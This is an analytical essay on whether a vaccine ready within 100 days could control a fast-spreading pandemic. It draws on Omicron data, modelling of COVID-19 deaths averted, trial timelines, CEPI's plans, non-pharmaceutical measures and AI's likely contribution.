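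Omicron shows how far a fast-spreading virus can travel even when surveillance works well. Scientists in South Africa sequenced it on 11 November 2021 (Esvelt, 2022, *Delay, Detect, Defend*). The country announced the variant on 25 November, and WHO designated it a variant of concern the next day. Canada reported its first case on 28 November (O'Brien, Caffrey and colleagues, 2022, *SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence among Canadian Blood Donors*), and Finland detected one on 29 November (Ahava, Jarva and colleagues, 2022, *Rapid increase in SARS-CoV-2 seroprevalence during the emergence of Omicron variant, Finland*).

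Denmark also found its first two cases on 28 November, and by 9 December it had registered 785, according to *Epidemiological characterisation of the first 785 SARS-CoV-2 Omicron variant cases in Denmark*. The count doubled every 1.3 days on average, but some of the rise probably came from laboratories looking harder for the variant. Even so, Omicron was already spreading widely in Denmark less than two weeks after its first detection there. Of the people whose place of infection was known, 91% had caught the virus inside Denmark, and for one in five cases investigators found no link to any earlier case.

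Omicron was also easy to find because laboratories around the world were already sequencing samples of the same virus. A new disease with ordinary symptoms, or with a long delay before symptoms, could spread undetected for much longer. Esvelt proposes sequencing all the genetic material in wastewater from airports and other travel hubs, and looking for any fragment that becomes exponentially more common, even one nobody recognises. In 2022 he estimated that a system covering all 328 American ports of entry would cost under $1 billion a year, and that a basic global version could cost as little as tens of millions. This could shorten the time a virus spreads undetected, but enough infected people would still have to pass through the monitored sites before the system could detect it.

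Case counts are a poor guide to I₀. Danish testing missed about a third of infections during the Omicron wave. In Gauteng, only about 4% of infections appeared in the official case count, based on the model's estimates. A government relying on that count would underestimate the outbreak by a factor of more than 20, or between four and five doublings.

### How many people a vaccine must reach

To stop an epidemic with a vaccine, health services have to bring the average number of new infections per case below one. Suppose they vaccinate a share c of the population, and the vaccine prevents a share E of the infections that vaccinated people would otherwise catch and pass on. Each case then produces R × (1 − cE) new ones. Setting this equal to one and solving for c gives the coverage needed:

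c = (1 − 1/R) / E

If a vaccine is 90% effective, the coverage needed to stop the spread, c, is 74% for a disease with an R of 3 and 93% for one with an R of 6. An R of 6 is realistic because COVID-19's Delta variant had a basic reproduction number of 5 to 6, according to *Sustained Low Incidence of Severe and Fatal COVID-19*. At that level, a vaccination campaign can fail to stop the spread even if it reaches more than 90% of people.

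The formula also sets a minimum for efficacy. If E is lower than 1 − 1/R, the required coverage exceeds 100% and vaccination alone cannot stop the spread. The minimum is 67% for an R of 3 and 83% for an R of 6. E is efficacy against infection and onward transmission, which may be much lower than efficacy against severe illness. By November 2021 about 75% of Canadians had completed their first course of COVID-19 vaccine, but by the following June half of the country's blood donors had evidence of infection. O'Brien and colleagues list weaker vaccine protection against Omicron infection among the reasons.

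People who have recovered from infection add to the immune share, so a country partway through an epidemic needs somewhat less vaccination than the formula suggests. But a country that vaccinated 1% of its population every day from day 100 would not reach 74% coverage until day 174, and the last people vaccinated would need another week or more to develop immunity. If infections kept doubling every seven days, they would double more than ten times in those 74 days.

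A vaccination campaign that falls short of the threshold can still save many lives, because vaccinated people are less likely to die even while the epidemic continues. Much of the disagreement about the 100-day goal is about whether the vaccine must stop the epidemic or only protect people during it.

### Omicron's first 100 days

Esvelt argues that a virus could spread too fast for a 100-day vaccine to stop it. He accepts that scientists can design a vaccine within 24 hours of sequencing a virus, but thinks testing, approval, manufacture and above all distribution are too slow. His main evidence is that Omicron had infected a quarter of people in the United States and as much as half of Europe 100 days after it was sequenced.

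The hundredth day was 19 February 2022. For the United States, Esvelt relied on *Seroprevalence of Infection-Induced SARS-CoV-2 Antibodies* (Clarke, Jones and colleagues, 2022), which tested tens of thousands of leftover blood samples every four weeks for antibodies that infection produces but the American vaccines do not. The share of people with these antibodies rose from 33.5% in December 2021 to 57.7% in February 2022, an increase of 24 percentage points. The samples came from people who had sought medical care, and some of the December infections would have been Delta. But the method cannot count reinfections, and it may miss some infections in vaccinated people. The estimate of "a quarter" therefore looks sound and may be low.

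The European figure is weaker. Esvelt took it from an article by the health statistician Christopher Murray, whose prediction that half the world would catch Omicron by March Fortune (2022) reported in January of that year. It was a forecast, and measured results varied a great deal between countries:

- In Denmark, Erikstrup, Laksafoss and colleagues (2022), in *Seroprevalence and infection fatality rate of the SARS-CoV-2 Omicron variant in Denmark*, used blood donations to estimate that 66% of healthy people aged 17 to 72 caught the virus between 1 November and 15 March. That period is about a month longer than Esvelt's, and probably includes some Delta infections.
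- In Helsinki, only 28% of people had evidence of any past infection in February and March, as O’Brien and colleagues report from the Finnish survey.
- In England, the ONS, the national statistics office, estimated that 70.7% of people had caught COVID-19 by 11 February 2022. This total goes back to April 2020, so it does not show how many caught Omicron.

A figure of half is therefore plausible for the worst-affected European countries but not established for the continent. Canada was less affected at first. The share of donors there with evidence of infection rose from 5% in November to 24% in February.

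South Africa has some of the best data, because researchers there had been taking blood from the same households since 2020. Sun, Tempia and colleagues (2023), in *Rapidly shifting immunologic landscape and severity of SARS-CoV-2 in the Omicron era*, found that the first Omicron wave infected 65% of participants at a rural site and 58% at an urban one. More than 60% of these infections were in people who had already been infected or vaccinated. Among people who had been neither, 81% caught it at the rural site and 76% at the urban one. With a wholly new virus that spread as easily, almost everyone would be in that last group.

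Counting the 100 days from WHO's designation instead of from the sequencing would strengthen Esvelt's case, since it would give Omicron another 15 days to spread. But Omicron arrived when conditions favoured its spread. O'Brien and colleagues point out that most countries were then relaxing restrictions, and the public had little desire to bring them back. Vaccines and earlier infections had made the disease less dangerous for most people, so they had less reason to avoid each other. Esvelt's comparison shows how fast a respiratory virus can spread when societies make only a limited effort to stop it, but a deadlier virus would probably provoke a greater effort.

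He also counts infections, not deaths. Erikstrup and colleagues estimated that about 6 in every 100,000 Omicron infections among healthy Danish adults were fatal. Medicine did not prevent those infections, but the vaccines people had received before Omicron arrived helped keep them alive. People would not have that protection in the first 100 days of an outbreak of a new virus.

### COVID-19 with a vaccine on day 100

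The best evidence for the 100-day goal comes from a model of what would have happened if the world had met it in 2020. Barnsley, Olivera Mesa and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19*, modelled the pandemic in 180 countries and territories, excluding China. The model moves people between four main groups: susceptible, exposed, infectious and recovered. For each country, the team worked out how easily the virus must have spread at each point to produce the country's excess deaths, meaning deaths above the normal number. They then reran the model with vaccination starting on 20 April 2020, 232 days earlier than in reality, and compared the deaths up to the end of 2021.

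If restrictions had stayed as they were, the earlier vaccine would have prevented a further 8.33 million deaths. That is 57% of the excess deaths in the period, so more than six million people would still have died. Of the deaths prevented, 4.80 million would have been in lower-middle-income countries and 1.33 million in high-income countries. Many poorer countries had vaccinated few people when Delta arrived in 2021, while in rich countries vaccines had already prevented most of the deaths they could.

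Barnsley and colleagues doubted that governments would keep restrictions in place once they had a vaccine, so they also modelled two ways of lifting them early. In the faster version, rich countries vaccinate 80% of adults and then lift all restrictions over two months. Other countries do the same after vaccinating 80% of people over 60. In the slower version, countries reopen schools first and lift the remaining restrictions over six months.

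| Vaccine supply and delivery | Restrictions unchanged | Lifted slowly, schools first | Lifted over two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on day 100, real-world pace of rollout | 8.33 million deaths averted | 7.12 million | 5.76 million |
| Same, with more manufacturing and stronger delivery | 11.01 million | 10.30 million | 9.20 million |

The second row assumes that every country can start vaccinating on 20 April without running out of doses, and that all reach 40% coverage within a year. Barnsley and colleagues say that the row's largest figure, 11.01 million, is unlikely in practice, because countries with that much vaccine would reopen sooner. In the fast-lifting column, which best reflects how governments would want to act, better manufacturing and delivery raise the number of lives saved by 60%.

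These estimates give a rough value for f. In *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022) estimated that the real vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths in their first year based on officially reported COVID-19 deaths, or almost 20 million based on excess deaths. Adding the larger figure to the roughly 14.6 million people who died gives a toll of about 35 million with restrictions but no vaccine. The real vaccines therefore averted nearly 60% of the harm, and a day-100 vaccine would have averted just over 80%, or about 75% if restrictions had been lifted quickly. These percentages are approximate because the two studies cover slightly different countries and periods. They also assume that the vaccine works (q = 1 in the earlier formula).

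Even in its first row, the model makes optimistic assumptions about manufacturing. Barnsley and colleagues assume that vaccinations start on day 100, which goes beyond the Mission's formal target, and that they proceed at the pace of the real rollout. By the time that rollout began, companies had been making doses at risk, before the vaccines were authorized, for months. Matching its pace in April 2020 would have required factories to start production within weeks of the virus's sequencing, before there were meaningful trial results. If mass vaccination began two or three months after day 100, the benefit would be smaller, though still large for a pandemic that lasted for years.

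Wider vaccination might also have changed how the virus evolved. It could have slowed the emergence of new variants, or favoured variants that escape immunity and brought something like Omicron sooner. Barnsley and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say which.

CEPI paid for the study, and one of its senior researchers sits on a CEPI scientific advisory board, although the funders had no role in the design or analysis. CEPI's *100 days to save eight million lives* (2024) leads with the estimate that assumes unchanged restrictions. The estimate of 5.76 million, which assumes restrictions are lifted faster, would have made a more cautious headline. Gregory Barnsley stressed in an announcement from LSHTM, his university in London, that the Mission involves more than faster vaccine development, and that better infrastructure and fairer access would also save lives.

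### Why Esvelt and the modellers can both be right

By day 100 of the original pandemic, the virus had infected far fewer people than Omicron had by the same point. The ONS reports that around 6% of people in England had caught COVID-19 before its survey began on 27 April 2020, a week after Barnsley and colleagues' hypothetical vaccine would have arrived. England was then in lockdown. Most of the deaths were still to come, so a vaccine could have prevented a large share of them. In Denmark, a new vaccine designed for Omicron and delivered on day 100 would have arrived after most people had probably already caught the variant.

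In the model, about four-fifths of the deaths that vaccines averted in their first year were averted by protecting the vaccinated people themselves. The rest were averted by indirect protection, meaning that vaccinated people passed the virus on less. Esvelt is probably right that a vaccine could not halt a fast virus in time, but COVID-19 vaccines saved millions of lives without halting the virus.

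This reasoning works best for a disease like COVID-19, whose risk of death rises steeply with age. Countries could prevent a large share of deaths by vaccinating older people first, which required far fewer doses than stopping transmission. If a disease killed people of all ages at similar rates, countries would have no small group to protect first, and the number of deaths prevented would depend much more on the number of doses.

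Neither case shows what a deliberate epidemic would look like. The modelling study supports a high f if the agent spreads no faster than the original COVID-19 virus did under restrictions. Esvelt's comparison supports a low f if the agent spreads like Omicron and people behave mostly as normal. An assessor who uses the 8.33 million figure as evidence for a medical backstop is therefore also assuming that governments will impose restrictions as severe as those of 2020 and keep them in place.

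### Buying time with non-pharmaceutical measures

Isolation, school closures, respirators and cleaner air lower R, the average number of people each infected person infects. Even a modest reduction in R greatly reduces the number of new infections after 100 days. Suppose, for illustration, that people infect others five days after catching the disease. One hundred days then contain 20 rounds of infection, and the number of new infections per round grows by a factor of R²⁰.

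| R | New infections per round after 100 days |
|---|---|
| 3 | about 3.5 billion times the starting number |
| 1.5 | about 3,300 times |
| 1.2 | about 38 times |
| 0.9 | about one eighth |

Halving R from 3 to 1.5 reduces the growth about a millionfold. It also halves the vaccination coverage needed to stop the outbreak growing, from 74% to 37% at 90% efficacy, but only while the measures that lower R stay in place. If a government drops them once coverage reaches 37%, R rises again and so does the coverage needed.

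Isolating sick people can achieve this on its own only if θ, the share of transmission that happens before symptoms or without any, is small. Even if everyone isolated perfectly from the moment symptoms appeared, each case would still infect θ × R others. To keep that number below one, θ must be less than a third if R is 3 and less than a sixth if R is 6. If θ is higher, health services also have to find infected people who feel well, by tracing contacts or testing widely.

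Esvelt thinks testing an entire population every day could in principle control most pandemics, if the test detects infections before people are most contagious and most infected people agree to isolate. He is less hopeful about contact tracing for fast-spreading diseases. People often pass on influenza only about two and a half days after catching it, which leaves tracers little time.

Several countries, most famously New Zealand, held COVID-19 back until they had vaccinated most of their people. New Zealand pursued elimination, and most of its COVID-19 deaths came after 2021, as Barnsley and colleagues note. Their study stops at the end of 2021, so it shows little about what an earlier vaccine would have done there.

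In December 2021, about 6% of Canadian blood donors had evidence of past COVID-19 infection, compared with around 30% in the United States. Canada's Atlantic provinces restricted travel from outside and, helped by their sparse population, largely escaped the virus until Omicron. By June 2022, 44% of donors there had been infected, but the restrictions had postponed most infections until after vaccination.

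Denmark followed a similar course. *Does natural and hybrid immunity obviate the need for frequent vaccine boosters* describes little spread there until late 2021, followed by mass infection in a widely vaccinated population. It gives these Danish estimates of deaths per 100,000 infections among people in their sixties and early seventies:

- 281 from March to October 2020, though with a very wide margin of error
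- 156 from October 2020 to February 2021
- 15 from January to April 2022

An infection in early 2022 was thus about a tenth as likely to kill someone of that age as one a year earlier. Vaccines explain only part of the fall, because Omicron was also milder. The Gauteng model put its fatality risk at about 30% of Delta's, though some of that difference may also reflect immunity. If the virus itself accounts for a threefold fall, vaccination, earlier infection and better treatment would account for the remaining threefold fall. Friis, Martin-Bertelsen and colleagues (2023), in *COVID-19 mortality attenuated during widespread Omicron transmission, Denmark, 2020 to 2022*, checked the Danish death count against excess deaths and two other measures, because infection was so widespread that some people who died while infected had died of something else. They also describe mortality as attenuated.

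These countries had to hold out for well over a year. A vaccine ready in 100 days would shorten the wait, making suppression a more realistic plan. In the fast-lifting scenario, Barnsley and colleagues estimate that countries would have spent an average of 70 fewer days under restrictions. But many countries could not hold out even with vaccines on the way. India suffered a severe Delta wave before it had vaccinated enough people, and South Africa had to keep restrictions in place to limit one. School closures did lasting harm to education, and poorer households generally find it harder to go without work. It would be unwise to assume that every government could repeat what Canada or New Zealand did, or that its citizens would agree to it a second time.

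### Respirators and germicidal light

Lockdowns are also limited because some people have to keep working. Esvelt estimates that about 10% of Americans provide food, water, energy, policing, health care and critical manufacturing. If a very deadly virus made these workers afraid to leave home, society could break down long before a vaccine arrived. He therefore proposes stockpiling respirators for them, ideally powered ones, which use a battery-driven pump to push filtered air into a mask.

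Even high-quality filters let a little through. Esvelt calculates that someone in a small room with a patient who has measles, one of the most contagious diseases known, might face as many as 10,000 infectious units, and that a powered respirator in perfect condition would let through between one and six. Wearers can also infect themselves by touching the outside of the equipment as they take it off. In 2022 Esvelt wrote that nobody had developed a respirator that was fully protective, affordable and comfortable enough to wear all day, though he thought developing one would probably not take any fundamental advance.

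Giving respirators to a tenth of the population would do more to keep services running than to stop the epidemic, since the rest could still infect each other. Slowing the spread among everyone else would require a measure that works without their cooperation. Better ventilation is one possibility. Passenger aircraft replace their cabin air more than 20 times an hour, and were considerably safer from COVID-19 than other indoor spaces. But bringing ordinary buildings up to that standard is expensive and often noisy.

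Esvelt puts more hope in ultraviolet light with wavelengths between 200 and 230 nanometres, usually called far-UVC. It kills viruses and bacteria in air and on surfaces but does not pass through the outermost layer of skin or eyes. Each dose of 1 to 2 millijoules per square centimetre reduces the number of infectious microbes by about 90%, so two doses leave about 1%. The safety results were encouraging as of 2022. Rats showed no visible eye damage at 3,500 millijoules per square centimetre, and hairless mice bred to be prone to skin cancer showed no effects after 66 weeks of receiving 396 millijoules per square centimetre a day, five days a week. Esvelt acknowledged that there were still few such studies. Very strong far-UVC light can also produce ozone, which is harmful to breathe.

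A 90% cut in airborne virus would probably reduce R by less than 90%, because people also infect each other at close range, where the light has little time to act, and in homes and vehicles that may have no lamps. The light and the respirators would also do much less against a disease that spreads mainly through bodily fluids. Even so, partial protection could have a large effect on an airborne epidemic, because halving R would prevent many infections over 100 days.

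Lamps and respirators can both be in place before anyone knows what the next threat will be. Lamps that are already installed slow an airborne outbreak from the first infection, including during the weeks before anyone detects it. If a government orders lamps and respirators only on day 0, they will have to be made and delivered while infections are doubling, just as the vaccine will.

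## From genetic sequence to authorised vaccine

Moderna finished designing its COVID-19 vaccine two days after the virus's genetic sequence became public. A regulator first authorised the vaccine 340 days later. Testing it in people took most of that time, so any plan to authorise a vaccine within 100 days has to change how those tests work.

### Where the 326 days went

Accounts of when the sequence was released differ by a day or two. The table counts days from 11 January 2020, as does CEPI's *Delivering Pandemic Vaccines in 100 Days* (2022).

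| Milestone | Moderna | Pfizer and BioNTech |
|---|---|---|
| Design finished | 13 January (day 2) | Programme began 27 January (day 16); four candidates ready by April |
| First clinical batch | 7 February (day 27) | By April, at about a week per batch |
| First volunteer | 16 March (day 65) | 23 April (day 103) |
| Efficacy trial starts | 27 July (day 198) | 27 July (day 198) |
| Main efficacy result | 30 November (day 324) | 18 November (day 312), after a first reading on 8 November |
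| First authorisation | 18 December, US (day 342) | 2 December, UK (day 326) |

Most of Moderna's dates come from its president's testimony to Congress, Hoge (2021), in *Hearing Before the House Energy and Commerce Committee*. *Project Lightspeed*, from the German company BioNTech, gives the early dates for the vaccine it developed with Pfizer, and Pfizer's *About Our Landmark Trial* gives the later ones. Two often-quoted Moderna figures, 42 days to deliver the first batch and 63 days to the first volunteer, are counted from 13 January, when the design was finished. The first batch was ready on 7 February but spent 17 days in testing before Moderna shipped it, according to the company announcement in Pharma's Almanac (2020).

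The intervals between these dates show where the time went:

| Stage | Moderna | Pfizer and BioNTech |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence to first volunteer | 65 days | 103 days |
| First volunteer to start of efficacy trial | 133 days | 95 days |
| Efficacy trial to main result | 126 days | 114 days |
| Main result to first authorisation | 18 days | 14 days |
| Total | 342 days | 326 days |

Human trials took up 76% of the time from genetic sequence to authorisation for Moderna's vaccine, and 64% for Pfizer and BioNTech's. Moderna began human trials 38 days sooner, but had lost this lead by the time the efficacy trials began. Moderna ran its two early trials separately, while Pfizer and BioNTech tested several candidates at different doses in parallel and then combined the second and third phases into one trial.

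These trials were still very fast. For the older vaccines CEPI used for comparison, large trials usually took 26 to 48 months and regulatory review took another 12. CEPI also found that COVID-19 developers had cut idle time between steps, such as waiting for committees to meet, from about a year to less than three weeks.

### Why high infection rates made the trials fast

In an efficacy trial, half the volunteers usually receive the vaccine and half a placebo, and the researchers wait until a set number of them have fallen ill, however long that takes. Pfizer (2020) planned a first analysis at 32 cases, but dropped it after talks with the US regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and waited for at least 62. It set the final analysis at 164. If a vaccine is 95% effective, only about 8 of those 164 cases would be in the vaccinated half.

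Suppose a trial has N volunteers, a share λ of unvaccinated people fall ill each month, and the vaccine has efficacy E. The placebo half produces λN/2 cases a month and the vaccinated half produces (1 − E)λN/2. Together they produce

λN(2 − E)/2

cases a month. With 44,000 volunteers, 95% efficacy and, for illustration, 0.5% of unvaccinated people falling ill each month, the trial collects about 116 cases a month and reaches 164 in six weeks. If only 0.05% fall ill each month, it takes 14 months.

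Isolation and respirators therefore give developers more time to make a vaccine, but they also slow the trial that has to show it works. AstraZeneca ran late-stage trials in South Africa and Brazil because there were few cases in the northern hemisphere at the time. A 100-day schedule makes this problem worse because the trial has to run early in the outbreak, when there are fewer cases. By the hundredth day of COVID-19, the world had confirmed just over 2 million cases, compared with almost 70 million by December 2020, according to CEPI's *What will it take*.

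Pfizer also had to wait for safety data, because the FDA wanted at least half the volunteers to have been observed for two months after their final dose. When Pfizer (2020) announced its first efficacy result on 9 November, it expected to reach that point in the third week of the month. Even if the virus had spread much faster and produced the cases sooner, Pfizer would still have had to wait for the safety data before applying in the US.

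### What scientists had prepared before 2020

Moderna had worked on coronavirus vaccines since 2015 and began building its American factory in 2016. Hoge told Congress that the company made more than 100 batches of mRNA for human trials in the two years before COVID-19. Scientists studying SARS and MERS, two related coronaviruses, had already identified the spike protein as the right target. They had also learned how to hold the protein in the shape it has before the virus enters a cell, which strengthens the immune response.

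The US National Institutes of Health and Moderna had planned a dry run to test how quickly they could respond to a new virus. When the sequence appeared over a weekend, Moderna's scientists started work on Monday morning, according to Boston magazine's *The Untold Story of Moderna's Race for a COVID-19 Vaccine*. BioNTech adapted production facilities it had built for cancer treatments, and Pfizer recruited volunteers through a trial contractor it had worked with since 2011.

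Developers therefore started the 326 days with a known target, a tested technology and a working production line. A vaccine against a virus from a less familiar family could take considerably longer. CEPI's comparison also covers only ten vaccines approved by October 2021, which took between 326 and 706 days to satisfy a strict regulator or WHO. It is good evidence of how long successful vaccines take, but not of how likely a vaccine is to succeed. CEPI acknowledges that vaccines may not work against every future pandemic pathogen, and cites HIV as a warning.

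### CEPI's route to 100 days

CEPI estimates that developers could get a vaccine authorised in 250 to 300 days if they used the best practice from 2020 at every step and regulators still required a full efficacy trial. Going faster means giving up some of the evidence that regulators had in 2020. The 100-day plan allows about 30 days to adapt a prepared vaccine and make trial doses, 60 days to test it, and 10 days for the final review.

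This schedule applies only if the new virus closely resembles one for which scientists already have a prototype vaccine with a known dose and safety record. CEPI expects 150 to 180 days if the prototype has only limited human data, and 200 to 230 days if developers have to establish safety and dosing from the beginning. All of these figures depend on governments and companies having made the other preparations in advance. A deliberate outbreak could involve a virus outside the best-prepared group.

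#### Adapting a prototype

With a prototype in hand, CEPI thinks scientists could design the new vaccine in about two days. Developers would start human trials at the same time as animal toxicity studies, instead of finishing the animal work first. On day 0 they would need:

- a prototype that people have already received in trials;
- laboratory tests that scientists can adapt to the new virus;
- raw materials and a factory ready to make trial doses.

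The 30 days look tight. CEPI itself allows five to seven weeks for making the first trial batches, and seven weeks is almost half the 100 days. But well-prepared manufacturers can be faster. In the 2026 Bundibugyo outbreak, the Serum Institute of India made trial doses in two weeks once it had the essential materials, according to CEPI's *100 Days into the Bundibugyo response* (2026).

The first volunteers would receive the vaccine before animal toxicity results for that exact product were complete, so developers would have to rely on results from the prototype and from other vaccines made in the same way. One worry is that a vaccine might make a later infection worse. Before starting its efficacy trial, Moderna (2020) required animal evidence that its vaccine protected against this effect.

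#### Merging and shortening the trials

In the fastest version, developers skip the small early trials and go straight to a large one, using one or two doses chosen from earlier work on the prototype. CEPI breaks down the minimum time for a single-dose trial that counts illnesses:

- one to two weeks to enrol thousands of people;
- at least two weeks after vaccination before counting infections;
- at least one week for symptoms to appear;
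- two weeks or more for the sickest people to reach hospital;
- about one week to analyse the data.

This comes to seven or eight weeks if nothing goes wrong. CEPI expects a two-dose trial to take 15 to 16 weeks, which is longer than the 100 days. A single-dose vaccine is therefore almost essential, unless scientists can predict the effect of the second dose from the response to the first. But protection from some single-dose vaccines fades quickly.

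On day 0, the world would need trial sites on every continent with trained staff, agreed protocols and lists of willing volunteers. To stay open between outbreaks, those sites need regular work and funding for it.

Merging phases removes the pauses in which a company would normally stop if the dose looked wrong or side effects looked worrying. It also shortens safety follow-up. Suppose trial doses are ready on day 30 and volunteers receive them over the next ten days. The typical volunteer is injected around day 35 and completes two months of follow-up around day 96, which leaves four days for analysis and review. A second dose four weeks after the first would move the end of follow-up to around day 124. So a single-dose vaccine could almost meet the FDA's 2020 rule within 100 days, but a two-dose vaccine could not.

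#### Measuring immunity instead of counting cases

Not waiting for volunteers to fall ill saves the most time. Researchers first compare the immune responses of vaccinated people who later caught the disease with those of vaccinated people who did not. If people above a certain antibody level rarely fall ill, researchers can use that level, called a correlate of protection, as a substitute for efficacy. They then only need to vaccinate volunteers and measure the antibodies in their blood, which they can do even when there are few cases.

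Regulators already accept this reasoning for some vaccines. They approve each season's updated influenza vaccine without a new efficacy trial, and they approved Moderna's Omicron update nine weeks after the change of strain. The FDA also agreed in advance to judge a chikungunya vaccine by the immune response it produced.

For a new virus, nobody has yet compared protected and unprotected people, so scientists would have to borrow a correlate of protection from a related virus. CEPI acknowledges that this is difficult even within a virus family, noting that some COVID-19 variants escaped immunity much better than others. Antibody levels in recovered patients or in animals may not reliably predict a vaccine's protection either.

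A borrowed correlate would have to be in place on day 0, along with a laboratory test that scientists could quickly adapt and blood samples from survivors to calibrate the test. The Bundibugyo outbreak showed that this preparation was incomplete. In August 2026, CEPI reported that it still could not measure an immune response rapidly, even though the virus belongs to the same family as the much-studied Zaire strain of Ebola.

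Regulators who rely on a correlate give up direct evidence that the vaccine prevents disease. They may also lose a good deal of safety evidence, because a trial that measures antibodies can be much smaller. If none of n vaccinated people has a particular side effect, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. BioNTech (2020) reported results from 43,448 people, half of them vaccinated, so a side effect that never appeared could still have affected about one person in 7,200. With 1,000 vaccinated volunteers, it could affect one in 333. If a country then vaccinated 10 million people, up to 30,000 could have a side effect that the smaller trial had missed, compared with about 1,400 after the larger trial.

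In 2020, China and Russia authorised vaccines using data on safety and immune response, without waiting for efficacy trial results. China authorised Sinopharm's vaccine on 22 July, 193 days after the virus's genetic sequence was published, and Russia authorised Sputnik V on 11 August, after 213 days. CEPI found no evident harm, though no strict regulator did the same. A country that skipped the efficacy trial but completed the other steps at their 2020 pace would still miss the 100-day target by about three months.

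#### Authorising early, for a few people first

CEPI's plan gives regulators about ten days for the final decision. They would review data throughout the trial and authorise the vaccine first for the people at greatest risk, then for others as evidence came in. On day 0, they would need an agreed list of what evidence is enough for each level of danger, an already reviewed safety file on the vaccine platform, and enough staff to deal with several developers at once.

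Regulators would authorise the vaccine without evidence of how well it works in the wider population or how safe it is over the longer term. Developers would have to collect that evidence afterwards, which could be difficult because fewer people will accept a placebo once they can get the vaccine.

CEPI recommends this route only for very serious outbreaks, such as those with high death rates and rapid spread. But early estimates of death rates are often wrong. Doctors tend to find the sickest patients first, which pushes the estimates up, and deaths lag behind infections, which pushes them down. Regulators would have to decide how much risk to accept while the estimates were still changing.

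One country's authorisation also doesn't apply worldwide. WHO added Sinopharm's vaccine to its emergency list about ten months after China approved it. Where national regulators repeat the whole review, a vaccine authorised in one country on day 100 could reach patients elsewhere much later.

#### Manufacturing at risk

CEPI estimates that developers could save about two months by starting to prepare factories and manufacturing processes as soon as they have chosen a candidate vaccine. AstraZeneca signed its first manufacturing agreements in April 2020 and began commercial production in early summer, while its second-phase trials were still running. Moderna agreed contracts with two manufacturing partners in May and June, before its efficacy trial started.

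This step risks money more than it risks the clinical evidence. On day 0, factories would need to be on standby, with contracts for materials and a funder who had already agreed to bear any loss. The number of doses they could make is a separate limit.

### What officials found when they rehearsed

In June 2026, senior health and defence officials worked through a fictional outbreak in Kuala Lumpur, in an exercise run by CEPI, RAND and the Brown University Pandemic Center. They had a limited number of tokens to allocate to the preparations they thought most useful. Both groups gave top priority to funding agreed in advance for research, trial doses and at-risk manufacturing. They thought trials would start late if small batches of trial-quality vaccine weren't available quickly.

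They also wanted countries to agree before an emergency that one trusted regulator's authorisation would trigger a shorter review elsewhere. They were less keen on near-real-time sharing of pathogen data between health and defence bodies, because some doubted that governments would do it in the current political climate. The report on the exercise concluded that the 100 Days Mission is not yet achievable and that the main barriers are often operational rather than technical.

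The exercise was useful for showing what officials would pay for, but its organisers did not design it to predict how long a real response would take. CEPI also helped run vaccine-development exercises in Seoul in February and Jakarta in September. CEPI's *Korea runs landmark pandemic simulation exercise to strengthen outbreak readiness* (2026) and CEPI's *Indonesia steps up Southeast Asia's outbreak preparedness with pandemic simulation exercise* (2026) announced these exercises as they began, so neither includes results.

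### How much time AI could save

If AI had designed Moderna's vaccine and reviewed the trial results instantly, the 342 days would have become 322. Better design tools could help much more against a virus whose weak point nobody knows, by improving the chance of getting a vaccine at all more than the speed of developing it.

AI has already shortened some administrative work in trials. Pfizer used it to check and clean data as they arrived, and closed its trial database 22 hours after the last cases were entered, instead of the typical three to six weeks. The 326 days already reflect this saving. Developers also used models to predict where infections would rise, and placed trial sites there. CEPI estimated in 2022 that wider use of the best enrolment methods would save only about one more week.

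More recent evidence also suggests that design is not the main delay. The errors in the Feldmans' test of protein-binding programs suggest that scientists would still need to check computer-made designs in the laboratory. In 2026, the first volunteers received Bundibugyo vaccines after 12 to 13 weeks. Moderna took just over nine weeks to reach that stage in 2020, when AI was far less capable. The comparison is rough, because the viruses differ and CEPI appears to count from the first case report instead of the sequence. But the delays CEPI describes came from limited access to animal testing, trouble moving samples and missing cross-border agreements, which a better design program would not have solved.

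At the Kuala Lumpur exercise, defence officials were keen on AI for early warning and for tracking how a pathogen evolves. Health officials were also interested, but had more doubts about cost and whether the tools were ready. Earlier warning would bring day 0 sooner, which would be valuable, but it wouldn't shorten the 100 days that follow.

AI could plausibly do much more than this. Between outbreaks, scientists could use it to design and compare prototype vaccines for many viral families, and they would have years to test the results. It could also search data from past vaccine trials for early signs of a strong immune response. Scientists usually wait 14 to 21 days after vaccination to measure the full response, so a reliable signal in the first week would shorten every trial that measures immunity. If AI could predict protection well enough for regulators to trust it, an immune study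 of a few weeks might replace an efficacy trial of about four months. AI could also draft applications, check them for errors and help short-staffed regulators review several vaccines at once.

Some developers hope to replace part of the placebo group with "digital twins", simulated patients built from volunteers' health records. This could let trials enrol fewer people, which would help when volunteers are scarce.

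The main objection is that much of a trial is spent waiting for biological effects to appear. The immune system needs time to respond, a second dose usually has to come weeks after the first, and some side effects are delayed. Digital twins can stand in for people who receive a placebo, but the vaccinated volunteers still have to be followed. Recruiting more people doesn't remove the wait, because following 60,000 volunteers for one week can't detect side effects that start in the sixth week.

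Predicting those outcomes would avoid the wait, but predictions require data. In 2022 CEPI considered the computing fairly mature and thought gaps in immunology were the main limit. AI has improved greatly since then, but on day 0 of an outbreak of a new virus, there are still no data on vaccinated people who have been exposed to it. An AI system therefore has to extrapolate from other viruses, as human scientists do.

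AI could therefore shorten the response considerably if it made regulators confident enough to accept less follow-up. That might well be the right choice for a disease that killed a large share of those infected. But anyone who expects AI to deliver a vaccine in 100 days is also expecting regulators to authorise it based on predictions about protection and safety, which no strict regulator did for a new COVID-19 vaccine in 2020.

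## What vaccine platforms can and cannot handle

A vaccine platform lets developers reuse most of one vaccine when they make the next, but they still have to work out what to put in it. For COVID-19 in 2020, that took about two days because the virus resembled others that scientists had studied for years. With a less familiar virus, a company could have a factory able to make doses within weeks and still not know what to put in the vaccine.

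### How the main platforms work

Developers mostly choose between three platforms: mRNA, viral vectors and proteins. All three expose the immune system to an antigen, a piece of the pathogen it can learn to recognise. The patient's cells make the antigen after an mRNA or viral vector vaccine, while protein vaccines contain antigen made in a factory.

An mRNA vaccine contains messenger RNA, a temporary set of instructions for making one protein, inside a tiny bubble of fat. The fat carries the RNA into cells near the injection site, and those cells make the protein for a few days. The immune system responds to the unfamiliar protein. To target a new pathogen, developers change the RNA sequence and keep the fat, the production line and most of the quality tests.

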